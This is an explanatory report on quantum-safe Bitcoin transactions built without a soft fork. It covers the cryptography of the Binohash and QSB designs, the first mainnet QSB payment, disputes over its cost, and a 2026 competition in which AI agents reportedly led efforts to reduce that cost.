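# The September 2026 competition in which AI agents cut the computing cost of quantum-safe Bitcoin transactions

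## Why Bitcoin needs quantum-safe transactions and who ran the competition

In September 2026, StarkWare, Yukon Research and Eigen Labs opened a public competition to reduce the computing needed for a Quantum-Safe Bitcoin (QSB) transaction, a payment that works under Bitcoin's existing rules and is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. StarkWare reported that the estimated computing cost fell from about $320 to under $67 within a week. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that AI models led the leaderboards.

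A laptop prepares an ordinary Bitcoin payment in a fraction of a second, so even $67 is a lot to spend on the calculation alone. The argument for spending it is that Bitcoin's way of checking who may spend a coin has a weakness, though no quantum computer can exploit it yet.

### How Bitcoin authorises a payment

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no bank or other central operator. Its record of payments, the blockchain, is public. Owning a coin essentially means knowing a secret number, the private key. The owner's software uses it to compute a public key, which others may see. To make a payment, the software uses the private key and the payment details to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the details. If someone alters the amount or the recipient, the check fails.

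Most payments use a signature method called ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. Its security comes from arithmetic that is easy in one direction only. The private key is a whole number d, the public key is a point Q on a fixed curve, and

Q = dG,

where G is a starting point that everybody knows and dG means G added to itself d times, under the curve's own rule of addition. Going from d to Q takes microseconds on a personal computer. Going back from Q to d is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and Milton and Shikhelman (2025), in *Bitcoin and Quantum Computing*, put the work for an ordinary computer at about 2¹²⁸ operations. By their reckoning the top supercomputer of November 2024 would need more than 100 quadrillion years for a single key. Cryptographers call this 128 bits of security: n bits means that an attacker needs about 2 to the power n attempts. Since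 2021 Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures, which differ from ECDSA in several ways but use the same curve and depend on the same problem.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. This lets it solve a few kinds of problem with shortcuts that ordinary computers can't use. One such shortcut is Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor devised in 1994. It finds a hidden repeating pattern in the curve's arithmetic, which reveals the private key. A thief with that key could sign payments exactly as the owner does, and the network would have no reason to refuse them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional finance has several safeguards against fraud, while on a blockchain one forged signature can mean a theft that nobody can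 reverse.

No existing machine can run Shor's algorithm on keys as large as Bitcoin's. Google's Willow processor, among the most advanced when Milton and Shikhelman wrote in May 2025, had 105 physical qubits. Physical qubits are so prone to error that a useful computer needs many of them to make one reliable qubit. People disagree about when a capable machine will exist. In a 2024 survey that Milton and Shikhelman cite, 10 of 32 experts put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at about 50% or more. Gizmodo, reporting in August 2026, found no consensus that the matter was urgent. Michael Saylor of Strategy, a company with very large bitcoin holdings, was among those who expected a serious threat to be more than a decade away, while researchers at the exchange Coinbase stressed that preparation has to start well before a code-breaking machine exists.

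### Exposed keys and waiting payments

Shor's algorithm needs a public key, and Bitcoin reveals only some public keys. In Bitcoin's early years, many payments recorded the recipient's public key directly in the blockchain. Milton and Shikhelman found that this old format accounts for about 0.025% of unspent outputs (the separate amounts in which Bitcoin records its coins) but about 8.7% of the value, some 1.72 million bitcoin. Most of that bitcoin has not moved since the days of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous founder. The newest format, Taproot, also exposes a public key.

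Other formats publish only a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Owners reveal the key when they spend, because the network needs it to check the signature. If an owner then receives more money at the same address, the new coins are protected by a key that is already public. Exchanges and other large institutions have often reused addresses in this way. Counting both reused addresses and the exposed formats, Milton and Shikhelman estimated that about 6.26 million bitcoin were at risk, worth roughly $650 billion at the time. An attacker could spend as long as necessary working on any of these keys.

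Owners who use each address only once face a much narrower danger. When they send a payment, their public key becomes visible, but the coins do not move until the network records the payment. The network records a new batch of payments about every ten minutes. In the meantime, an attacker who could derive the private key from the public key fast enough could sign a rival payment of the same coins and try to have it recorded first.

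Milton and Shikhelman cited an earlier estimate that deriving one key would take hours to days, too slow to catch most waiting payments. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google Quantum AI, estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes, which is less than the average time between Bitcoin blocks. They withheld the quantum circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a cryptographic proof that circuits of the stated size exist. Outsiders can therefore verify the size of the computation, but the estimates of qubit count and running time also depend on assuming superconducting qubits with a certain error rate, in quantities that nobody has built.

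The type of quantum hardware matters as much as the number of qubits. Superconducting and photonic machines have short operating cycles, and Babbush and colleagues expect the first large ones to be able to attack payments in transit. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines are slower, and the first large ones would probably threaten only keys that had been visible for a long time. If the slower machines come first, an owner who never reuses an address and avoids the exposed formats is fairly safe for a while. Hiding the key until the moment of payment won't be enough if the faster machines come first, so payments will have to be secured by something other than elliptic curves.

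### Why hash functions hold up better

A hash function turns any data into a short output of fixed length and is infeasible to reverse. Bitcoin relies on hash functions throughout. The best known, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit output, and changing one letter of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the old one.

Shor's algorithm doesn't work against hashes, because hashing scrambles its input and leaves no repeating pattern of the kind the algorithm exploits. A quantum computer can instead use Grover's algorithm, a general search method that cuts the number of attempts to roughly its square root. Against a 256-bit hash, that means about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, which leaves the hash about as strong against a quantum computer as ECDSA is against an ordinary one today. Grover's algorithm also gains little when an attacker divides the work among many machines. This is one reason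 Milton and Shikhelman judged the quantum threat to Bitcoin's mining limited but the threat to its signatures clear.

Cryptographers have known since the 1970s how to build signatures from hash functions alone. In the simplest kind, a one-time signature, the signer publishes the hashes of a set of secrets and later signs by revealing some of them. Each set is safe to use only once. But Bitcoin has no built-in command for checking such a signature on a payment.

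### Changing the rules, or working within them

The obvious remedy is to add a quantum-safe signature method, but no one can impose it alone, because thousands of independent parties run the software that enforces Bitcoin's rules. Nodes are the computers that keep copies of the blockchain, check every payment against the rules and pass valid ones along. Miners gather waiting payments into blocks and compete to add the next block to the blockchain by computing huge numbers of hashes. A new signature method would normally be introduced through a soft fork, as Taproot was in 2021. A soft fork tightens the rules in a way that lets nodes that haven't upgraded still accept new blocks, but it needs wide agreement to succeed.

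Agreeing on changes to Bitcoin is slow. Milton and Shikhelman proposed about two years for emergency measures and about seven for a thorough move to quantum-resistant signatures, with work on both in parallel. Quantum-resistant signatures also use more resources than elliptic-curve ones. Babbush and colleagues note that some earlier proposals to raise the bandwidth that nodes need ended in disputes and in hard forks, which are changes that are not backward-compatible and can split a currency in two. They still recommend starting the move to quantum-resistant signatures at once, with simpler protective measures in the meantime.

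QSB avoids the need for agreement. In April, Avihu Levy (2026) proposed in *Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transactions Without Softforks* to build a hash-based payment from commands that Bitcoin already has. Each payment requires a heavy computation, and the result is a nonstandard transaction, which ordinary nodes will accept in a block because it is valid under the rules but will not relay. The sender therefore has to take it directly to a miner who is willing to include it.

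### The organisers

Levy works at StarkWare, which focuses mainly on zero-knowledge proofs and scaling blockchains. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Blockchains can use proofs from this family to confirm a large batch of payments without repeating all the work. StarkWare's version, the STARK, is built on hash functions, and the company describes it as resistant to quantum computers by design. The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson has joined StarkWare's scientific advisory board to advise on the quantum resistance of STARKs and on quantum resistance more broadly, including Bitcoin's.

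In July 2026 StarkWare (2026) also announced a show about the quantum threat to Bitcoin, made with a partner named Rizzo, in which later episodes would examine QSB among other proposals. StarkWare employs the designer of QSB, helped to run the competition and published the figures for its success. The company therefore has a strong interest in QSB looking affordable, which is a reason for caution about the reported fall in cost to under $67.

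Eigen Labs develops EigenLayer, a system built on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network. EigenLayer lets holders of Ethereum's currency pledge their coins as a guarantee for outside services. The company has extended this into a business in verifiable computing, which lets customers check a computation's results without trusting whoever ran it. The competition was similar to that work because the organisers had to confirm what programs submitted by strangers achieved. Yukon Research was the third organiser.

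### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December, less than three months after the competition opened, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of the government's classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. The NSA protects those systems and gathers foreign signals intelligence. Post-quantum cryptography consists of methods that should withstand a quantum computer. The NSA (2026) gave the familiar reason that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read once they have the means. It also gave a new reason, which was that leading AI companies had disclosed to the government "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

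The agency issued a second statement that day with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The three bodies linked the disclosures to the latest AI models' success on unsolved problems in mathematics, and judged that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Paoletto (2026) reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for a faster transition. The next day NIST (2026), the standards institute that chose the American post-quantum methods, said it remained confident in them after assessing research that Anthropic had reported.

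None of these bodies named an algorithm. The experts Geller (2026) interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to move quickly. After those interviews, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are keeping their methods secret.

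It is not known whether any of this affects Bitcoin. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what outsiders had pieced together. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the hidden finding might be an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported that a source he considered reliable had said one such curve, P-256, was broken, but he cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Neither claim has been confirmed. Bitcoin uses a different 256-bit curve, secp256k1, which would not necessarily share a flaw found in P-256. If a practical attack of this kind did work on secp256k1, ordinary computers could threaten Bitcoin's exposed keys, and hash-based payments would be useful much sooner than the quantum forecasts imply.

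Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin has no management that could set such a date. Until its users agree on a soft fork, owners can protect their coins only in ways the current rules allow.

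## How the published QSB design works

An ECDSA signature shows that the owner of some coins approved a specific payment, including its recipient and amount. A hash can easily show that the owner approved a payment. Most of Levy's design is for tying that approval to a specific recipient and amount.

### Why a secret behind a hash is not enough

Each amount of bitcoin on the blockchain has a locking script, a short program that sets the conditions for spending it. To spend the coins, the owner supplies an unlocking script with data that meets those conditions. Both scripts are written in Script, a simple language with commands for hashing. An owner could, for example, lock coins to the hash of a secret number and spend them later by revealing the number.

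When the owner reveals the secret in a payment, a thief could copy it into another payment that sends the same coins elsewhere, before the network records the first. Babbush and colleagues write that with such a lock, "anyone can spend once the puzzle is solved". An ordinary ECDSA signature on the payment prevents this today, but it would not stop a thief who could forge ECDSA signatures. Joseph Kearney, technical adviser to the Quantum Resistant Ledger (QRL), a rival cryptocurrency with quantum-safe signatures, described this attack in QRL's *Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Without a Soft Fork?* (2026), writing that the spending condition was quantum-safe but the transaction was not.

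The revealed secrets therefore have to depend on the payment. In a one-time signature, the contents of the payment determine which secrets the owner reveals. A thief who changed the recipient would have to reveal different secrets, which only the owner knows.

But to check such a signature, a script must compare it with some representation of the payment, and Script has no command that supplies one. A script cannot read the recipient or the amount, or get a hash of the whole transaction. Script's built-in signature checks use all those details but return only a yes or a no.

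### Binohash: a digest made from a selection

Six weeks before Levy's paper, *Binohash* (Linus, 2026) showed how to use those yes-or-no checks to produce a digest of the payment, a short string that stands for its contents. Robin Linus, of ZeroSync and Stanford University, posted the paper to a developers' forum on 25 February with another use in mind. Services known as bridges move bitcoin to and from other networks, and their operators have to prove what a particular Bitcoin payment did. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter, described Binohash as a collision-resistant hash function, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two payments with the same digest.

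Binohash exploits an oddity in how old Bitcoin scripts check signatures. Before checking an ECDSA signature, a node hashes the payment details together with the relevant part of the locking script. The signature must match the result, here called the signing hash. In the oldest kind of script, the command OP_CHECKMULTISIG, which checks several signatures at once, deletes any copies of those signatures from the script text before it computes the signing hash. Programmers call this step FindAndDelete. It was originally meant to stop a signature from signing itself, and Linus knows of no legitimate use for it in standard scripts.

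Linus fills the locking script with dummy signatures, which authorise nothing. The spender selects some of them for the command to check, and FindAndDelete removes exactly those. Every selection leaves a different script text behind and so gives a different signing hash, even though the recipient and the amount stay the same. With ten dummy signatures, of which the spender selects five, the number of possible selections is

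C(10, 5) = 10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.

That is about 8 bits of information, since 2⁸ is 256. For real use, Linus embeds 120 dummy signatures and has the spender select eight, which gives about 2³⁹·⁶, or 840 billion, possible selections. Binohash is named after the binomial coefficient, C(n, t).

Linus adds a puzzle so that the selection depends on the payment. The signing hash must have a property so rare that only about one selection in the whole range will produce it for a given payment. The spender's computer tries selections until it finds one that works. In the small example, that might be signatures 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, and those five numbers would be the digest. A payment to someone else would have different signing hashes, so the selection that solves its puzzle would almost certainly be different. The script can use the numbers because the spender already has to list them in the unlocking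 script to specify which signatures the command should check.

The locking script contains the hash of a secret next to each dummy signature. To sign the digest, the spender reveals the secrets for the selected positions, and the script hashes each one and compares the result with the stored hash. This is a one-time signature of a kind called HORS. Linus uses two rounds, each with its own 120 dummy signatures, and the spender reveals sixteen secrets in all. With a single round, an attacker could find two payments with the same digest in about 2⁶³ operations, which Linus considers too few. Two rounds raise the figure to about 2⁸⁴. An owner can spend each Bitcoin output only once, so a one-time signature works well, provided the owner never releases two different payments of the same coins.

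The dummy signatures must pass the check for every possible payment, so Linus relies on a second old quirk. One of Bitcoin's signing modes, SIGHASH_SINGLE, is supposed to cover just one of a payment's outputs. If the payment has no output in the matching position, old scripts use the number 1 as the signing hash, whatever the payment contains. A signature made for the number 1 is then valid for any payment arranged in this way, and it can be very short. Linus's dummy signatures take nine bytes each, against about 73 for a normal one, so 240 of them take 2,160 bytes. Normal signatures would take 17,520, which exceeds the 10,000-byte limit on a locking script.

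### Replacing the puzzle

Binohash on its own would not stop a quantum attacker, because its puzzle concerns the length of an ECDSA signature. Such a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. If z is the signing hash, d the private key and k a number that the signer picks for the occasion, then r is the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and

s = k⁻¹(z + d·r),

where all the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed large number. Small values of r and s take fewer bytes to write down. The smallest r for which anyone knows the matching k takes 21 bytes instead of the usual 32, and its k is one half. Linus chooses the key so that with this k the formula reduces to s = 2(z + 1). The signature is then short only if z starts with a long run of zeros, and the only way to find such a z is to try many candidates. The main version of Binohash requires a signature of 55 bytes instead of 60, which takes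 about 2⁴² attempts.

This assumes that nobody can find k for a point with a smaller r. But finding k from kG is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm solves. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Quantum Safe Bitcoin Scheme Achieves 118-Bit Security Against Shor’s Algorithm Threat* quotes Levy's explanation that an attacker with a quantum computer could find k for a point with r as low as 1. The signature would then be short without any search, so its length would no longer prove that anyone had done the work. Levy notes that once someone found the k for r = 1, everyone could use it to build stronger puzzles, but anything created under the old puzzle would be vulnerable.

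QSB keeps the dummy signatures, the selections and the secrets, and replaces the puzzle. Levy's version relies on a property of ECDSA called key recovery. Given a signature and a signing hash, anyone can compute a public key for which that signature is valid. The locking script contains a fixed signature. For each candidate payment or selection, the payer's computer calculates the signing hash, recovers the matching public key, and hashes that key with RIPEMD-160, an older hash function with a 20-byte output. The attempt succeeds if the 20 bytes happen to have the format of a valid signature.

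Bitcoin accepts signatures only in a strict encoding, DER, which includes markers for r and s and their lengths. In a 20-byte signature, four bytes must have particular values, two more must give lengths that add up correctly, and neither r nor s may start with a 1 bit. A random string meets these conditions with a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Could Be Quantum-Safe Without Protocol Changes, New Proposal Claims* gives this as one in 70.4 trillion. Linus had already arrived at about 46 bits for such strings in an appendix on shrinking Binohash scripts.

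Nodes can check the answer with the commands they already have. An ordinary signature check confirms that the public key belongs to this payment. Another command hashes the key, and a second signature check treats the hash as a signature and fails if its format is wrong. The script still uses ECDSA, but EtherWorld's *Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transactions Proposal Targets 6.9M BTC at Risk* explains that the security no longer depends on it. A thief with a quantum computer could derive the private key behind every public key in the payment, but those keys would not help produce a RIPEMD-160 output in the right format.

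The new puzzle also fixes a weakness that Linus had found in Binohash. A byte at the end of each Bitcoin signature, called the sighash flag, sets which parts of the payment the signature covers, and a script cannot inspect it. One setting leaves out the recipients and amounts, which would let an attacker keep the digest and redirect the money after about 2⁴² operations instead of 2⁸³. This doesn't matter for bridges, because separate software checks the whole transaction afterwards and rejects the wrong flag, but ordinary payments have no such check. In QSB, the fixed signature in the locking script includes the flag that covers the whole payment, so an attacker cannot substitute a different flag.

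### Building a payment

Before any search starts, the owner must have coins in an output with a QSB locking script that contains dummy signatures and hashes of the secrets. The owner must also decide whom to pay and how much. The software in Levy's repository then works in three phases, which EtherWorld summarises.

The payer's computer first runs the pinning search, which varies two fields of the transaction, the sequence number and the locktime, that don't affect who receives what. Each variation gives a new signing hash, a new recovered key and a new RIPEMD-160 output. The search stops when an output has the format of a signature, and the payment is then tied to those exact transaction details. Any later change to the recipient, the amount or the fee would give a different signing hash, and the payer would have to repeat the search.

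Pinning increases the computation needed to tamper with a payment. A thief has to make about 2⁴⁶ attempts for each variation of a fraudulent payment before testing whether its digest matches the payer's. Without pinning, the thief could produce endless variations with almost no computation until one matched.

The digest search comes next and has two rounds. In the first, the payment's details stay fixed while the computer varies the selection of dummy signatures until the recovered key again hashes to a value in the signature format. The second round does the same with another selection. The two selections together form the digest.

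The final assembly takes very little computing. The software recovers the remaining public keys, picks out the secrets for the selected positions and puts everything into the unlocking script.

Few people own enough graphics processors (GPUs) for the searches, but a payer can rent them without trusting the provider. The Quantum Insider's *New Proposal Claims Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Without a Fork* describes an arrangement in which the payer creates the secrets on a secure device, sends the search to outside GPUs and checks the result locally. Because the searches don't need the secrets, a dishonest provider could waste the payer's money or return a wrong answer, but could not sign a payment.

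### Why forging is harder than paying

The payer can use any selections that solve the puzzles, but a thief is limited to the payer's selections, because the payer's transaction reveals only the secrets for one particular digest. To redirect the money, the thief would need a different payment with the same digest. The thief would have to pin a fraudulent version, test whether the payer's selections also solve its puzzles, and start again with another version when they don't, which is nearly always. The payer's total work is the sum of three searches done one after another, but the thief has to meet every condition with the same payment, and the chance of that is found by multiplying the chances of meeting each one.

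According to published accounts of Levy's paper, a thief would need about 2¹¹⁸ attempts, which corresponds to 118 bits of security. The payer needs about 2⁴⁶ attempts for a single search in which each attempt has a 2⁻⁴⁶ chance of success. The thief would need about 2⁷² (nearly five sextillion) times as many attempts as that search.

Cryptographers call this kind of security second-preimage resistance, since the thief has to match a digest that somebody else has already produced. Collision resistance, which is weaker, applies when one attacker prepares both payments and needs only some pair with the same digest. QRL puts QSB's collision resistance at 78 bits, slightly less than Binohash's. This matters to a bridge, whose own operator might cheat. An owner protecting coins from strangers depends mainly on the 118 bits of second-preimage resistance.

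Those figures allow for Shor's algorithm but not Grover's. With both, Kearney puts second-preimage resistance at about 69 bits and collision resistance at about 65, and considers 69 bits too low for a system that holds money. Kearney compares that figure with NIST's lowest category of post-quantum security, which the article gives as 128 bits against a quantum attacker. The comparison is too severe, because NIST defines the category by the work of finding a 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, and Grover's algorithm would cut that work to 64 bits by the same rough count. Against ordinary computers, though, QSB's 118 bits do fall a little short of AES's 128. Levy argues that Grover's algorithm is much less practical than Shor's, partly because running this search on a quantum computer would take many extra qubits. Kearney accepts that most specialists agree.

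### Room in the script

Bitcoin allows a script of this type at most 201 operations and 10,000 bytes, and the designs come close to both limits. Linus's two-round version uses about 199 operations and 8,028 bytes. Selecting nine dummy signatures per round instead of eight would take 220 operations, and Bitcoin would reject the script. The operation limit also explains the choice of HORS, which takes 48 operations to check sixteen secrets. Signing an 80-bit digest with an earlier method adapted to Script would have taken about 440. QSB fits within the same limits with the help of what Levy calls "bonus keys", which make better use of the available operations.

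This leaves little scope for strengthening QSB by adding more signatures or another round. Levy also cannot move the design to a format with more room, because SegWit, the 2017 upgrade that introduced newer kinds of script, dropped FindAndDelete, and Taproot lacks it too. An older Bitcoin format hides a script behind a hash, but it limits that script to 520 bytes. The full locking script therefore has to appear in the output, which ordinary nodes treat as nonstandard. Linus had test transactions mined through Slipstream, a service that the mining company Marathon set up in 2024 for such transactions, and accounts of QSB in April named the same service. Linus estimated a mining fee of about $40 for a Binohash transaction of roughly 10,000 bytes, separate from the cost of the search.

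### Cost and testing in April 2026

According to EtherWorld, the repository's estimate for renting GPUs for one QSB payment was $75 to $150. In the same week, QRL gave a range of $75 to $200, and Quantum Zeitgeist reported "a few hundred dollars". The September competition started from a cost of about $320, more than twice the top of the repository's range.

Linus had estimated that Binohash would cost less than $50. QSB's puzzle takes about sixteen times as many attempts, and each attempt involves more work. The Binohash search needs only hashing, because the formula for s is so simple, but a QSB search also has to recover a public key for each candidate, which requires elliptic-curve arithmetic. Bitcoin-mining chips can't help with either search, because they are built to hash 80-byte block headers. Each Binohash attempt hashes about 9,000 bytes with a different set of dummy signatures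 removed, and GPUs handle that kind of variation much better.

The signature format fixes the odds of success at about 2⁻⁴⁶ per attempt, and hence the average number of attempts, but the computing needed for each attempt depends on how well the software is written. Kearney called the expense "a structural cost of the scheme" and saw no parameter that could lower it. Linus, however, described the Binohash search program as unoptimised and expected large gains from better use of memory and from processing selections in batches. In Linus's second round, part of the input also stays the same from one attempt to the next, so a program can hash that part once and reuse the result.

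As of April, nobody had made a complete QSB payment. yyctrader reported in *StarkWare Researcher Publishes Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Transaction Scheme* that the pinning search had succeeded after about six hours on eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, or about 48 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Unchained's *StarkWare's Quantum Safe Bitcoin Scheme Requires No Protocol Changes* gave the same account and added that the digest search and the broadcast were unfinished. According to QRL, the digest search accounts for most of the cost, so the estimate of $75 to $150 depended largely on this unfinished step. Linus's tests offered some support for the general approach. They included a transaction on the live Bitcoin network, but its digest was only four bytes (32 bits) long, compared with roughly 79 bits in the full design.

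StarkWare's notice of 9 April nonetheless said that Levy's paper "proves that Bitcoin transactions can be made quantum-resistant today". The paper had a mathematical construction and a partly tested program behind it, and the first live transaction followed in August. Levy's own description was more modest. The Block's *StarkWare researcher proposes 'quantum-safe' Bitcoin transactions without a soft fork* (2026) quotes the paper as calling QSB a "last-resort measure". Levy gave three reasons: the method is too expensive and slow for all of Bitcoin's users, making a payment is complicated, and some uses are not covered, among them the Lightning Network, a system for fast payments that settles on Bitcoin. The paper also says that research on changes to Bitcoin itself must continue. Levy is a co-author of one such change, BIP-360, a proposal for quantum-resistant addresses. (BIP stands for Bitcoin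 Improvement Proposal.)

### Could Bitcoin remove the quirks?

QRL's main objection is that QSB depends on two mistakes in early Bitcoin software, FindAndDelete and the SIGHASH_SINGLE bug, which later script formats dropped or bypassed. Kearney asks whether anyone would trust significant sums to behaviour that survives only because nobody has removed it. If a rule change removed either quirk, QSB would stop working, and owners might have no valid way to spend coins locked under it. QRL is a competitor, and the article ends by recommending QRL's own approach, but the technical point is correct.

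In 2019 Matt Corallo proposed a soft fork, the Great Consensus Cleanup, that would have made FindAndDelete invalid. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue Consensus Cleanup*, the plan to invalidate obscure operations in old scripts drew objections because somebody might hold a signed payment that uses one of those operations and cannot take effect until a future date. If the rules changed before then, that person would lose the money, and nobody else could have known the payment existed.

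Linus wrote in February that the current version of the clean-up, BIP-54, leaves FindAndDelete valid. The proposal, *Consensus Cleanup* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024), sets new rules for block timestamps, for transactions of exactly 64 bytes and for the special transaction that pays the miner, none of which affects FindAndDelete or the SIGHASH_SINGLE bug. To keep blocks from taking too long to check, it also limits each transaction to 2,500 signature operations in old-style scripts. Poinsot and Corallo chose a limit over disabling features because of the fear of confiscation. By their count, a script like Linus's would use at most 45 of the 2,500. QSB has the same two-round layout and the same cap on operations, so it should also stay far below the limit.

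Linus's statement still held late in 2026. Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork* lists the year's discussions of BIP-54, which covered matters such as 64-byte transactions, timestamps and slow blocks. None of them returned to the 2019 ban. In July, the developer darosior (2026) submitted code for Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*. The code was still under review in November. It includes the limit of 2,500 and activates the new rules only in a local test network. The developers would have to decide separately whether to activate them on Bitcoin itself.

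Removing the quirks would take a soft fork, and QSB exists because soft forks are hard to agree on. Kearney suspects that developers would have to add a replacement alongside the old behaviour instead of deleting it. The risk looks small for an owner who needs QSB for a few years, until Bitcoin adopts a quantum-safe signature. It is larger for someone who locks coins away for decades, because a later soft fork could still ban what BIP-54 leaves alone.

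## What the August 2026 transaction showed and what it left unprotected

On 26 August 2026, the first complete QSB payment went into the Bitcoin blockchain, in block 964,199. In April, Levy's software had finished only the pinning search, as Unchained reported. Tomer Giladi, a StarkWare engineer, helped Levy turn the design into a working payment. The mining company MARA, formerly Marathon, received the payment through its Slipstream service and included it in the block.

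The QSB output held only 10,000 satoshis, worth about $8 at the price of $80,000 per bitcoin given in Gizmodo's *The First Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin Transaction Has Been Mined*. A satoshi is Bitcoin's smallest unit, one hundred-millionth of a bitcoin.

The Defiant's *StarkWare Says it Confirmed a Quantum Safe Bitcoin Transaction on Mainnet* gives the other details from the public record. The transaction that created the QSB output, on 16 July, took up 10,125 bytes because the full locking script has to appear in the output. It paid a fee of 30,000 satoshis. The August payment was much smaller, at 1,403 bytes. Its inputs, the existing outputs it spent, were the QSB output and another worth 39,179 satoshis. A single new output received 44,000 satoshis, and MARA kept the remaining 5,179 as its fee. At Gizmodo's price, the two fees came to about $28, more than three times the value of the coins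 in the QSB output.

The extra input was probably included to trigger the SIGHASH_SINGLE quirk, which QSB's dummy signatures rely on. The quirk requires an input with no output in the matching position, and the transaction's second input has no matching output.

### What the blockchain record proves

Every node that received block 964,199 ran the payment's scripts and would have rejected the block if the scripts had failed. The record therefore proves that the payment was valid under Bitcoin's existing rules and that a miner accepted it. If the locking script follows Levy's published code, the record is also good evidence that the searches work, because the only known way to get a 20-byte hash in the format of a signature is trial and error.

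The August payment did not show that the design resists a quantum computer. Nobody has a machine that could attempt the theft, and nodes would have accepted the payment even if the design had a flaw. They also accepted Linus's live test of Binohash, whose puzzle a quantum computer could defeat. The Defiant notes that the claim of quantum resistance comes from StarkWare and Levy and is not verified on the blockchain. The claim depends on the reasoning in Levy's paper, including the figure of roughly 118 bits that The Quantum Insider reported in April.

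The payment also avoided the public exposure that QSB is meant to make safe. A thief would normally look for public keys and secrets in the mempool, the public pool of payments waiting for a miner. This payment went straight to MARA, so outsiders first saw its contents when the block appeared. Mempool.space, a website that tracks the pool, labels the payment "Not seen in Mempool".

StarkWare's announcement claimed more than this. According to Ur Rehman's *StarkWare Researcher Demonstrates Quantum-Resistant Bitcoin Transaction*, it said the funds in the transaction would remain safe even if a powerful enough quantum computer arose tomorrow. But a QSB locking script needs most of 10,000 bytes, and the whole August payment is 1,403 bytes, so the 44,000 satoshis cannot have gone into another QSB output. QSB protected 10,000 satoshis from July until the August payment, and since then the money's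 safety has depended on the address that received it.

The announcement also misleadingly said that the software tries millions of candidates until it finds one that does not expose the public key, and The Block's *First quantum-resistant Bitcoin transaction successfully executed, StarkWare says* (2026) repeated this. A QSB payment does reveal public keys, but its security does not depend on hiding them. A single search also takes about 70 trillion attempts on average, far more than "millions".

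### Two accounts of the computing cost

In August, a StarkWare spokesperson put the computing cost at $150 to $200. In September, StarkWare said the payment had taken about 3,100 GPU-hours on roughly 100 GPUs, at a cost of about $320.

The 3,100 GPU-hours of work in the September account would take a hundred GPUs about 31 hours, which is compatible with the August announcement that a payment takes "hours of computing". The price works out at about 10 cents per GPU-hour. Some press reports from August also give costs closer to the higher figure. Le (2026) wrote in *Bitcoin Tests Quantum-Safe Mainnet Transaction Without Protocol Upgrade* that StarkWare had put the cost at several hundred dollars, and Crowdfund Insider's *StarkWare Confirms First Quantum-Safe Bitcoin Spend on Mainnet, Without a Protocol Change* gives the cost as "a few hundred dollars". Neither report is strong evidence, because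 Le's article carries a note that ChatGPT refined it, and Levy's paper had used a similar phrase for its own estimate months earlier.

StarkWare has not publicly explained the difference. The spokesperson may have assumed a lower rental price, since 3,100 GPU-hours would cost $150 to $200 at 5 to 6 cents each. The lower figure may also have left out part of the work. Le says that the repository's estimate of $75 to $150 covers only some of the search phases, so someone using it could easily have underestimated the cost.

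A third possibility is that the spokesperson gave the cost of a typical payment and the September account gave the cost of this one. The searches depend heavily on luck. If each attempt succeeds with a very small probability p, the chance that a search is still running after n attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a search takes 1/p attempts on average. About 39% of searches finish in less than half the average, and about 14% need more than twice the average. Two payments made with the same software on the same machines could easily differ in cost by a factor of two, so the cost of one payment is a poor guide to the usual cost. The choice between the two accounts matters for the competition because StarkWare used $320 as the baseline for measuring savings.

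### Using QSB in practice

The computing costs the same however much bitcoin is moved. By StarkWare's September figure, it cost about 40 times as much in August as the coins in the QSB output were worth. A computing cost of $320 would be 0.04% of a ten-bitcoin transfer, worth $800,000 at Gizmodo's price. QSB therefore makes most sense for a large holding that the owner rarely moves.

Such an owner needs a willing miner both to create a QSB output and to spend it, because ordinary nodes relay neither transaction. So far, MARA has accepted these transactions through its Slipstream service. If it stopped, owners of QSB outputs would have to find another miner before they could spend their coins. They also have to wait for the miner that accepted their transaction to win a block, whereas any miner can include an ordinary payment.

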